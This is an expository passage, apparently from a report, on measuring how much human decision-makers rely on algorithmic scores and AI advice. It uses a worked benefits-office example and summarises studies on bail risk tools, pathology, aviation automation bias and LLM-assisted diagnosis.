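Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average only about 30% of the way towards outside advice. They also cite a study in which general practitioners moved on average about 54% of the way towards AI assessments of cancer risk.

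The formula becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. An officer who starts at 78, sees 80 and ends at 83 gets a weight of 2.5 for a change of five points. Researchers often set weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0. Rosbach and colleagues point out that this can pull the average towards the middle and hide the true size of the effect.

Another version of the formula uses absolute distances, so it always stays between 0 and 1. It divides the distance from the first estimate to the final one by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The officer who moved from 40 to 70 still gets 30 / (30 + 10) = 0.75. But this version doesn't distinguish stopping short of the advice from overshooting it, so an officer who went from 40 past the advice of 80 to 100 also gets 60 / (60 + 20) = 0.75.

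Averages can also hide how people use advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) separates how often people change their answer from how far they move it when they do. An average weight of 0.5 could come from officers who always move halfway to the score, or from officers who ignore it in half of their files and copy it in the rest. In the second case, the score alone would have determined the final number for half of the claimants.

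The weight also depends on how far the advice is from the first estimate. In six experiments, Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) found that people gave less weight to advice that was very close to or very far from their own estimate than to advice in between (*Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*). So a tool could show a lower average weight than a rival simply because its scores are closer to reviewers' own estimates.

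Schultze and colleagues also found that advice could affect people who gave it no weight. When the advice was close to their own estimate, they often kept the estimate but became more confident in it. An officer whose view matches the score may therefore feel surer of a refusal and less inclined to look for contrary evidence, and none of the measures described so far would detect this effect.

### Policy capturing

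When an office has years of decisions on record but no first judgements, an analyst can use policy capturing, which infers from past decisions how much each piece of information counted. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) gives the basic equation, which comes from a psychological theory known as the Brunswik lens model:

J = β₀ + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + …

J is the judgement, each C is a piece of information (a "cue"), and each β is the weight the judge appears to give that cue. For the benefits office, the cues might be income, savings, household size and the score. The weight on the score estimates how much a decision would shift if the score rose by one point and the other recorded facts stayed the same. The analyst needs to put the cues on a common scale before comparing weights, because a point of score and a pound of income are different units.

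*Whose Alignment?* cites earlier research in which practitioners weighted factors differently in their actual decisions than their organisation's guidelines specified. Asking the officers how they weigh things would be easier, but their answers might also differ from how they decide.

An analyst who does have first judgements can include them as a cue. Rosbach and colleagues did this with their pathologists' estimates of tumour cells and found that the system's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the pathologist's own earlier estimate. *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena* (Rebholz, Biella and Hutter, 2024) also proposes regression weights instead of ratio formulas, partly because the formulas tie researchers to one experimental set-up.

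Regression can also estimate a separate weight for each of several sources of advice. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made a forecast, saw recommendations from an "enterprise" AI and a "personal" AI, and then gave a final forecast. The fitted weights were 0.35 for the participant's first forecast, 0.37 for the enterprise AI and 0.28 for the personal AI. The enterprise AI had the largest weight, which is the criterion in New York City's rule.

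Two methods of estimating the weight of advice can produce different results from the same data. In a regression that pools all the forecasts, rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast have the most influence. Averaging the weight of advice for each participant and then across participants avoids this.

Policy capturing has a more serious problem when the score depends on the same facts as the other cues. Suppose a benefits score equals twice the number of late declarations plus the number of address changes. One officer looks only at the score, while another never looks at it but reads each file and treats a late declaration as twice as serious as an address change. They will make the same decision on every file, so no regression can show which of them relied on the score.

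Real scores seldom match the recorded facts so exactly, but strong correlation still makes the weights imprecise. A small change in the sample can shift much of the apparent influence between the score and income. Missing information causes errors too. If officers respond to a worrying letter that isn't in the database, and claimants with such letters tend to have high scores, the regression will attribute the letter's effect to the score.

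### Random variation and cut-offs

An analyst can avoid these problems if something other than the file determines whether reviewers see a score, or which score they see. If reviewers are shown scores for a random selection of files, the files with and without scores should be alike on average, including in ways that nobody recorded.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail or can go free on a signed promise to return. A risk tool produced a recommendation for every case, but judges saw it only in a randomly selected subset. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and 69.9% when they did not, a difference of 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

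Most of the agreement would therefore have existed without the tool. Showing the recommendation reduced disagreement from 30.1% of cases to 24.5%, a drop of a little under a fifth, compared with 82% in the invented benefits office. This is a net figure, since some judges may have moved away from the recommendation while more moved towards it. The overall share of cash bail decisions hardly differed (25.2% without the recommendation and 25.6% with it), so tracking only that share would have missed the effect.

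This design needs no first judgement, but it measures only the average effect and doesn't show which defendants' decisions the score changed. It is also less reliable when the same judge decides cases both with and without the score. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models judges who see cases one after another, so that earlier cases can affect later decisions. A judge who has seen the tool's recommendations all morning may start to decide cases in line with them even when they are hidden, which would make the tool's influence look smaller than it is. Assigning each judge to work either always with or always without the score would reduce this problem but require many more judges.

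Where nobody has run a trial, a cut-off can sometimes provide similar evidence. Kentucky used a risk tool that gave defendants between 0 and 24 points. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges saw only whether a defendant was low risk (up to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). From June 2011, a state law recommended no money bail for the low and moderate groups. Defendants with 13 and 14 points had very similar records, but only those with 13 received the recommendation.

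The label also changed from "moderate" to "high" at the cut-off, so simply comparing defendants on either side would have been misleading. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) therefore measured the gap between the two sides before the law, when only the label differed, and subtracted it from the gap afterwards. By this method, lenient decisions rose by around 40% for defendants just below the cut-off.

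The law also required judges to consider the risk category, which some might previously have ignored. To allow for this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. She estimated from judges' behaviour there that they had already used the categories in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. These are relative increases, so a rise from 30 to 40 lenient decisions per 100 would count as about 33%. The estimate may not hold for a defendant with 2 points, whom judges might have released anyway.

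The Dane County and Kentucky studies compare similar cases with and without a recommendation. A test for sole reliance instead holds the score fixed and checks whether decisions still vary with the file. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed such a test. Child welfare hotline workers there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls to investigate, and for a time the system displayed some scores wrongly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared calls with similar displayed scores. When the display showed 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others.

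If workers had relied only on the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups at the same rate. They must have used other information, either from the call or from the county's records, which they could still consult. When the displayed score was too high, the pattern was much weaker except among the highest scores. The results rule out sole reliance on the score across the hotline as a whole, but the score may still have outweighed everything else in many calls.

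### Process traces

Unlike final outcomes, software logs and written reasons can show how a reviewer reached a decision. They are most useful for identifying information the reviewer did not use. If an officer never opened the claimant's medical report, and no summary of it appeared elsewhere, the report cannot have affected the decision. A record that the officer opened the report is much weaker evidence that they used it, because they may have closed it without reading it.

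Time per file has similar limits, because ten minutes might include a phone call. A difference in reading time between files scored "yes" and files scored "no", as with the recruiting manager's green and red files, is better evidence if the files are equally long.

Written reasons are better evidence when they contain details that the system did not supply. "Claimant's hospital stay explains the missed appointment" suggests that someone read the file, whereas a standard sentence repeated across 300 refusals suggests the opposite. However, an officer may write even a detailed explanation to justify a score they have already accepted.

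People are also poor judges of what influenced them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate products after reading a description, and again after seeing an AI summary of customer reviews and the reviews themselves, in varying order. The summaries had more influence when they came first. Participants consistently said the reviews were more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes changed their product ratings more. Rating products is very different from deciding benefit claims, but an officer who says the score was "only one factor" could be sincere and still be wrong.

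Process traces matter more when the system produces text instead of a number. If a chatbot drafts an assessment with arguments on both sides, there may be no single recommendation to accept or override. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much a user's text changes between draft and final version, and tracking whether users click through to sources. An officer who changes two words of a drafted assessment and signs it without opening any of the documents it cites has probably relied on it heavily.

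### The cost of asking for a first judgement

Recording a first judgement can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's conclusions immediately, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. The second group agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right. When it disagreed with them, they rarely revised their diagnosis and were less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. The extra step did not make them take longer.

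A switch rate from a study that asks for a judgement before showing the score may therefore understate how often the score determines the decision in an office where reviewers see it straight away. Most laboratory evidence comes from such studies. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before receiving advice, and only 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). The recruiting manager who sees the colour rating and the answers together works under the less studied arrangement.

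First judgements may also become less independent over time. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* found that repeated use of a diagnostic tool could influence the answers participants gave before they saw its advice on the next case. Years of working with a score may similarly shape officers' first judgements, in which case a low switch rate would partly reflect that earlier influence.

An office could limit these effects by collecting first judgements on a small random sample of files and hiding the score on another. The first sample would show which decisions changed after staff saw the score, and the second would show whether asking for first judgements had distorted the result.

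### Which measure fits which legal phrase

The legal tests call for different evidence, and some of it is missing from the benefits office's counts.

| Legal phrase or test | Best-fitting measure | Result for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| "Based solely on automated processing" (EU) | Whether decisions vary with the file when the score is the same | 36 overrides, which count only if they reflect facts in the files |
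| "Draws strongly" on a score (SCHUFA) | Switch rate for unfavourable scores, or the effect of hiding them | 82% overall, but the office needs the figure for "no" scores |
| "Meaningful human involvement" (UK), and California's similar test | Process traces for each decision, plus a check that staff can enter an override | Unknown |
| Extent to which profiling produced the decision (UK) | Share of outcomes that change without the score | 16.4% |
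| More weight than any other single criterion (New York City) | Regression weights on a common scale, with random variation in the score | Unknown without the other file facts |
| Use of the score to overrule human conclusions (New York City) | Switches that a rule or the software forced on the officer | At most 164 |
| Able to alter the outcome (Colorado's 2024 text) | Any change in outcomes when the score is removed | Met |

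The refusal rate that the CJEU accepted in SCHUFA was in effect an agreement rate, which Offices A, B and C could all produce.

Most of these measures also describe a whole caseload, while a claimant usually challenges one decision. An 82% switch rate makes it likely that an officer who initially disagreed with the score in a disputed file ended up following it, but a record of that officer's first judgement would be much stronger evidence.

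## Measuring whether reliance is excessive

Whether an 82% switch rate is excessive depends on how often the score is right when it contradicts the officers. To find out, the benefits office needs the correct decision for each file as well as its record of the officers' first judgements. Suppose a panel of specialists works out the correct decision for all 1,000 files without seeing the score or the officers' answers.

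In the 800 files where the officer and the score agreed from the start, the panel found both right in 760 and both wrong in 40. In the 200 disputed files, the score was right in 140 and the officer's first judgement was right in 60. Officers switched to the score in 119 of the 140 files where it was right, but also in 45 of the 60 where it was wrong.

### Four outcomes and two ratios

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) sorts disputed cases into four outcomes by who was right and what the reviewer did next.

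| Disputed files | Officer switches to the score | Officer keeps the first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Score right, first judgement wrong (140) | Correct AI reliance: 119 | Under-reliance: 21 |
| Score wrong, first judgement right (60) | Over-reliance: 45 | Correct self-reliance: 15 |

Each row gives a ratio:

- Relative AI reliance: of the files where the score could have corrected the officer, the share in which it did. Here, 119 / 140 = 0.85.
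- Relative self-reliance: of the files where the score could have misled the officer, the share in which the officer held firm. Here, 15 / 60 = 0.25.

A perfect reviewer would have 1 on both measures. Someone who always follows the score has 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. The officers are much closer to the reviewer who always follows the score.

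Neither ratio counts the 800 agreed files, since agreement alone doesn't show reliance. Schemmer and colleagues think this matters ethically, because talking a competent person into an error is different from confirming a mistake they would have made anyway.

Many studies nevertheless count every case, which changes the results considerably. Across all 1,000 files, the officers' final answer matched the score in 85 of the 100 files where it was wrong and 879 of the 900 where it was right. Their over-reliance rate is then 85% instead of 75%, and their under-reliance rate about 2% instead of 15%. Including the files where the officers already agreed with the score overstates how readily they deferred to it when they disagreed.

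The ratios fit yes-or-no decisions best. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, participants chose between a common cold, influenza and dengue fever, so a person and a system could disagree and both be wrong, which none of the four outcomes covers.

A single figure would hide a change in only one of the ratios. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was right for half of the reviews. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 0.30 and relative self-reliance was 0.72, roughly the reverse of the benefits office's ratios. Highlighting the words behind each recommendation raised the first ratio to 0.39 and left the second almost unchanged at 0.69. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations using examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations listing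 features, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation, though both estimates were imprecise.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with advice drawn from several kinds of data. Explanations raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to the paper, the overall gain should not be read as evidence that participants became better at telling good advice from bad.

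### Officers and score together

The panel's answers also show how well the office would have done under other arrangements.

| Who decides | Correct files | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Officers alone (first judgements) | 760 + 60 = 820 | 82.0% |
| Score alone | 760 + 140 = 900 | 90.0% |
| Officers with the score | 760 + 119 + 15 = 894 | 89.4% |
| Best possible choice between the two | 760 + 200 = 960 | 96.0% |

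The score improved the officers' decisions considerably, while the officers made the score's decisions slightly worse. Their 36 overrides corrected 15 wrong scores and spoiled 21 right ones, a net loss of 6 files. Schemmer and colleagues express this as a general condition. People and system together beat the system alone only if

relative self-reliance × IA > (1 − relative AI reliance) × CA

IA is the number of files where the score is wrong and the first judgement is right, and CA is the number where the score is right and the first judgement is wrong. For the benefits office, the left side is 0.25 × 60 = 15 and the right side is 0.15 × 140 = 21.

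For yes-or-no decisions, this means checking whether more than half of the overrides are right. The officers were right in 15 of 36 overrides, or 42%. An office that has never recorded a first judgement can still run this check, because the check requires only the scores, the final decisions and the correct answers.

The officers showed some discernment. If they had switched in a random 82% of the disputed files, they would on average have followed the score in 114.8 of the 140 files where it was right and kept their own decision in 10.8 of the 60 where it was wrong. Adding the 760 agreed files gives 885.6 correct decisions, 8.4 fewer than the officers achieved. The evidence is modest, because random choice would do at least as well as the officers about 7% of the time.

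Accuracy can also rise when reviewers get no better at telling good advice from bad. For this reason, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, separate the quantity of reliance from its quality. In their example, a system is right in 7 cases out of 10. A reviewer who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations at random will be right 58% of the time on average, and one who accepts 9 at random will be right 66% of the time. An employer who saw accuracy rise by eight points after a training course might conclude that staff had learned to judge the advice, even if they were only accepting more of it.

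### Too much reliance or too little

The benefits office seems to have both over-relied and under-relied on the score. Officers wrongly accepted it in 45 files and wrongly rejected it in 21, so over-reliance was their more common mistake. But they would have done better by following the score every time, which suggests under-reliance.

Guo and colleagues found this contradiction in published research and traced it to the usual definition, under which people should follow advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Reviewers don't know which advice is right and can only judge how likely it is to be right from what they can see. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging it by the strategy behind it. Following a reliable score can be a good strategy even in a file where the score is wrong.

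Guo and colleagues turn the second idea into a calculation. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the file, the first judgement and the score, and must choose between the two answers. This person knows how often each answer is right in files of that kind, but not which is right in the file at hand. The calculation uses these quantities:

- y is the correct answer, yᴴ the human's first judgement, yᴬᴵ the score and a the final decision.
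- γ = Pr(a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ) is the reliance level, which is the switch rate written as a probability (Pr). The officers' γ is 0.82.
- γʳ is the ideal decision-maker's reliance level. A higher γ counts as over-reliance and a lower one as under-reliance.
- S is the scoring rule, which assigns a payoff to each decision given the correct answer. Here it is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one.
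- R∅, the rational baseline, is the better of the two results from always following the human and always following the score (900 files).
- R, the rational benchmark, is the ideal decision-maker's expected result.
- Rᵐ is the best expected result for an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the score as often as the officers did.
- B is the officers' actual result (894 files).
- Δ = R − R∅ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

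The shortfall between R and B then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the score too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong files.

Both depend on R, and R depends on how informative the files are. The next table shows three possibilities for the benefits office, all consistent with the same 894 correct decisions. It gives the losses as numbers of files, before dividing by Δ.

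| What the disputed files reveal | γʳ | R | Rᵐ | Lost through reliance level | Lost through poor discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every file shows which answer is right | 70% | 960 | 936 | 24 | 42 |
| 50 files contain a letter that the system lacks, and officers are right in 40 of them | 75% | 930 | 921.6 | 8.4 | 27.6 |
| The only clue is the doubt that led officers to override 36 scores | 100% | 900 | 894 | 6 | 0 |

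In the first two cases the officers over-rely on the score, because an ideal decision-maker would follow it less than 82% of the time. In the third they under-rely on it. Their doubts were somewhat informative, since their initial judgments were right in 42% of the files where they overrode the score and only 27% of the files where they switched to it. But even in the overridden files the score was more likely to be right, so the best policy was always to follow it. Δ is therefore zero, and the two ratios are undefined.

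So neither the 82% nor the 6-file gap shows whether the office over-relies on its score. That depends on what a careful reader could have learned from the files, which is hard to establish when every file is unique. Guo and colleagues suggest two bounds on this. Treating each file as its own kind gives an upper bound, because hindsight then identifies the right answer every time, as in the first row. Grouping similar files, and checking on separate data that the groups predict who will be right, gives a lower bound.

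In the second row, most of the loss comes from poor discrimination, so officers would gain by looking for the letter, but telling them to trust the score less would not help. If they overrode 20 more scores at random among the files where they had switched, they would lose about 9 more correct decisions.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not improved the results because people relied on the AI too much. Participants did follow the AI more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little, and following it on the wrong questions lowered it far more.

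In another of the reanalysed experiments, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at it than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by adding the participants' opinions to the AI's predictions. An experiment like this can't show much about whether people and systems complement each other, however the participants behave.

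The framework assumes that the reviewer picks one of two answers, so it does not yet cover a reviewer who moves part of the way towards a numerical score.

### No common yardstick

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found three ways of defining it. Ten studies used what they call the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision with the correct answer. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the appropriateness view. Two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. In the benefits office, the same files get different labels depending on which view is used.

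| What happened | Files | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right, answer kept | 760 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Both wrong, answer kept | 40 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Score right, officer switched | 119 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Score right, officer held firm | 21 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
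| Score wrong, officer switched | 45 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Score wrong, officer held firm | 15 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |

A paper could therefore report "over-reliance" in 85, 45 or 164 files without miscounting. The dominance view applies the word even to the 119 files where switching was right. Anyone comparing two studies needs to check which cases each one counted.

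The studies also differ in what they report. Of the 22 studies, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance. Relative AI reliance was reported in 10 and relative self-reliance in 9. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has not settled on common measures.

The choice of participants is a bigger obstacle to applying the results to a benefits office. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, often online crowd workers, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven simulated the AI instead of building one. A crowd worker who spends half an hour on hotel reviews has little reason to learn when the system fails, whereas an officer who has handled claims for ten years may know its weak points well or may have stopped looking for them. Most of the studies also measured one-off encounters, so they provide little evidence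 of how reliance changes with experience.

### Disputed, delayed and missing answers

All of these measures need a correct answer for each case, and a few errors in those answers can reverse a conclusion. The benefits officers got 6 more files wrong than the score did. If the panel was wrong about 3 of the 21 overrides it judged bad, the officers matched the score, and a fourth such mistake would put them ahead. If the panel members had seen the score, they might have leaned towards it, which would make the officers' overrides look worse than they were.

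Some decisions have no agreed answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice, and cites earlier work in which AI advice influenced people's moral judgements even when the advice was inconsistent. Inconsistency allows a limited test even without an agreed answer, because if a system gives a yes and a no on two identical files and a reviewer follows it both times, one of the decisions must be wrong.

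Ibrahim and colleagues add that text from a language model may be partly right, so a reviewer can sensibly accept one paragraph and reject the next. For open-ended uses, they propose judging reliance by whether people achieved what they wanted, if necessary days or weeks later. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the system and not achieving what one wanted. This definition can be used where there is no known correct answer, but because it considers only the outcome, relying on good advice and then having bad luck would count as over-reliance.

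In other settings a correct answer exists, but the decision prevents anyone from observing it. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a judge who imposes cash bail never learns whether the person would have returned to court without it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It can make a harsh reviewer look more accurate than they are, because the records eventually show every mistaken approval but not the unnecessary refusals.

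Ben-Michael and colleagues found a partial solution in their Dane County trial, which randomised whether the judge in each case saw the risk tool's recommendation. Both groups of cases should therefore contain the same proportion of people who would behave well if released. If judges who saw the recommendation released 10 more such people per 1,000 cases, they must have imposed unnecessary bail on 10 fewer. This gives the difference in unnecessary bail decisions between the groups, even though nobody can count those decisions in either group.

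By this method, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. The tool never decided cases alone in the trial, so the researchers could only estimate a range for its error rate. But the tool alone made significantly more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime than the judges did with or without its help. It tended to recommend bail for people who would have caused no trouble. Dane County is the opposite of the invented benefits office, because following the score every time would have made decisions worse.

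The trial's definition of a correct decision is also narrow, because it depends only on what a person would do if released without bail. If someone would miss court whether or not they had paid bail, requiring it counts as correct, although it would achieve nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision might depend on what the person would do both with and without bail, but accounting for both requires stronger assumptions.

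### Unequal costs

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. Ben-Michael and colleagues relax this by calculating a weighted risk:

risk = p₁₀ + ℓ₀₁ × p₀₁

In their trial, p₁₀ is the share of all cases in which a judge releases someone who then misses court or offends, and p₀₁ is the share in which a judge imposes bail on someone who would have done neither. The weight ℓ₀₁ is how much the second mistake counts relative to the first. When ℓ₀₁ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

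Weighting the errors by how bad they are can also change the verdict on the benefits office. Suppose all 36 overrides changed a refusal to an approval. The officers then corrected 15 wrongful refusals but approved 21 people who did not qualify, which added six errors overall. Their overrides still did more good than harm if wrongly refusing someone is more than 1.4 times as bad as wrongly paying someone (21 / 15). Many people would put the ratio well above that for a claimant with no other income, though a finance ministry might not.

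Guo and colleagues' scoring rule can include such weights, and the appropriate level of reliance then depends on them. But the data cannot show which weights are right. Two analysts with the same 1,000 files can disagree about whether the officers relied too much on the score because they disagree about how bad a wrongful refusal is.

### What accuracy leaves out

If the office accepts equal weights and finds no useful clue in its files, then on accuracy alone it should stop its officers from overriding the score, which would gain 6 correct decisions per 1,000. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance by performance, but they point out that people can also judge it ethically, since humans have a duty of oversight when the stakes are high.

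A claimant might reasonably prefer the more accurate process, and human review did not help the 21 people whose correct scores the officers overrode. But the law in many places requires a person to consider each case individually, and an office that always follows its score fails to do this for everyone, including the 900 people whose cases it decides correctly. Someone who receives individual consideration can add facts and ask a named person for reasons. These opportunities have some value even to a claimant who loses, and none of the ratios in this section measures whether claimants had them.

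Total accuracy also does not show who is affected by the errors. The 60 files where the officers were right and the score was wrong might be scattered at random, or they might mostly belong to people whose circumstances the database records badly, such as those with long hospital stays. In the second case, always following the score would raise total accuracy but concentrate the mistakes on one recognisable group. The office would have to calculate both ratios separately for that group to find out.

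Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people who hand over their judgement for long enough can lose the skill and motivation to exercise it. The officers' unaided accuracy of 82% reflects years of deciding claims themselves, and it could fall if they stopped. The office would gain its 6 files now, but if a change in benefit rules later made the score unreliable, the office might have nobody left who could tell.

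## Experiments with wrong or randomly chosen advice

In an office, wrong scores appear unpredictably and often nobody recognises them. Experimenters avoid this problem by inserting errors themselves or choosing the advice at random, then comparing people who saw different advice on the same case.

### Flight simulations in the 1990s

Skitka had 80 undergraduates perform her flight task, which involved monitoring gauges and a map. Half the students had an automated aid and half had only the instruments. Each student completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. Every session contained 100 events that called for a button press. The aid handled 88 of these correctly, failed to announce six, and gave wrong instructions on the other six.

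Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 of the same six (3%) for unaided students. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six (65%), even though it contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. Nearly a quarter of them followed it all six times, and only one student never did.

The average numbers of correct responses show both sides of the aid's effect. Subtraction from the reported totals gives the split between the two kinds of failure.

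| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed, so they did better overall. If they behaved the same way whatever the failure rate, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. They probably wouldn't, since people tend to check an aid more when they see it fail often.

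Summaries of this research sometimes leave out the gain from automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes a flight-task comparison of this kind, and its abstract reports that people without automation outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect aid. In the NASA figures, that is true only of the 12 events where the aid failed.

On average, the students estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable both in announcing events and in its instructions. It was actually 94% reliable in each, so a belief that it was infallible does not explain why they followed it. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map tended to make more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66). Those who estimated that the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to make fewer. Suspicion may have protected them, or their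 estimates may have been higher because they had caught more of the aid's mistakes.

A second study, with 144 students, found somewhat lower error rates: 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six each.

Students have little at stake and no flying experience, so the researchers also tested professionals. Aviation Today (2000) describes a simulation in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes in which the automation sometimes failed, and afterwards asked them how they had made their decisions. The pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there. A pilot who recalls a warning light that never came on will sincerely report having checked the automation against other evidence.

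### Planted errors in medical advice

The flight aid gave short instructions, and a user could see that one was wrong by glancing at a gauge. Advice from a large language model is harder to check because it comes with a plausible explanation and the reader may have nothing to compare it with.

Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and were free to consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for 22 physicians and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the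 other 22.

Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

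These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups saw the same sound advice. If the errors did not worsen performance on those three, the loss on the other three was about twice the average loss, or 28 points.

The 14 points are the difference between two groups that both received AI advice, so they don't measure harm relative to doctors working alone. The trial had no group without AI, and good advice may have raised the comparison group above its unaided level. If the physicians would have scored 80% by themselves, sound advice raised one group by about 5 points, and the mixture of sound and wrong advice lowered the other by about 7. If they would have scored 73%, even the flawed advice did no net harm. The trial shows that the physicians relied on the advice, because its content changed their diagnoses, but not whether they would have done better without it.

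Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images without AI help. Two weeks later, the experts estimated the same images again with an AI prediction on the screen. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum share needed for one kind of DNA sequencing.

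In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, an expert switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold. The switch corrected a wrong judgement 29 times and overturned a correct one 38 times. Those 38 cases are 7% of all aided assessments, a share the researchers call the automation bias rate. Earlier studies found similar rates of 6–11% in other medical specialties.

The 7% rate understates how often misleading predictions led experts to abandon a correct answer, because the denominator includes images on which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate also depends on the mix of images. The AI was highly accurate on about half of them and made substantial errors on the rest, so a hospital with a system better matched to its images would have fewer such reversals.

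The AI's advice may not have caused some of the 38 reversals. Experts who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, don't always give the same number, so an estimate of 24% can become 27% without any advice. This variation is less likely to explain the results on the full scale, where final estimates moved systematically towards the AI's prediction, even when it was inaccurate.

The experts became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and with a ten-second countdown it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. But when they moved an estimate across the treatment threshold to agree with the AI, they were wrong more often than right. A hospital that checked only the average error would miss this, because a tool can improve most estimates slightly and still move some to the wrong side of the threshold.

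The experts' confidence was a poor warning sign of over-reliance. It rose from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale when the AI was present, and they relied on the AI more in assessments where they felt more confident.

### Wrong advice from a person

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the conclusion Qazi and colleagues drew from their trial, on the grounds that wrong information harms reasoning whoever supplies it. A doctor who reads "probable migraine" in a referral letter may also stop looking for a bleed, but that would not be automation bias.

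The objection doesn't change the size of the 14-point difference, and the source of the misleading suggestion hardly matters to a patient or to a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. But it does affect what the hospital should do about the problem. A course on the weaknesses of language models at least addresses the right cause if doctors defer to machines in particular. If they defer to any confident suggestion, the course addresses the wrong cause, and the hospital should also worry about misleading suggestions in referral letters.

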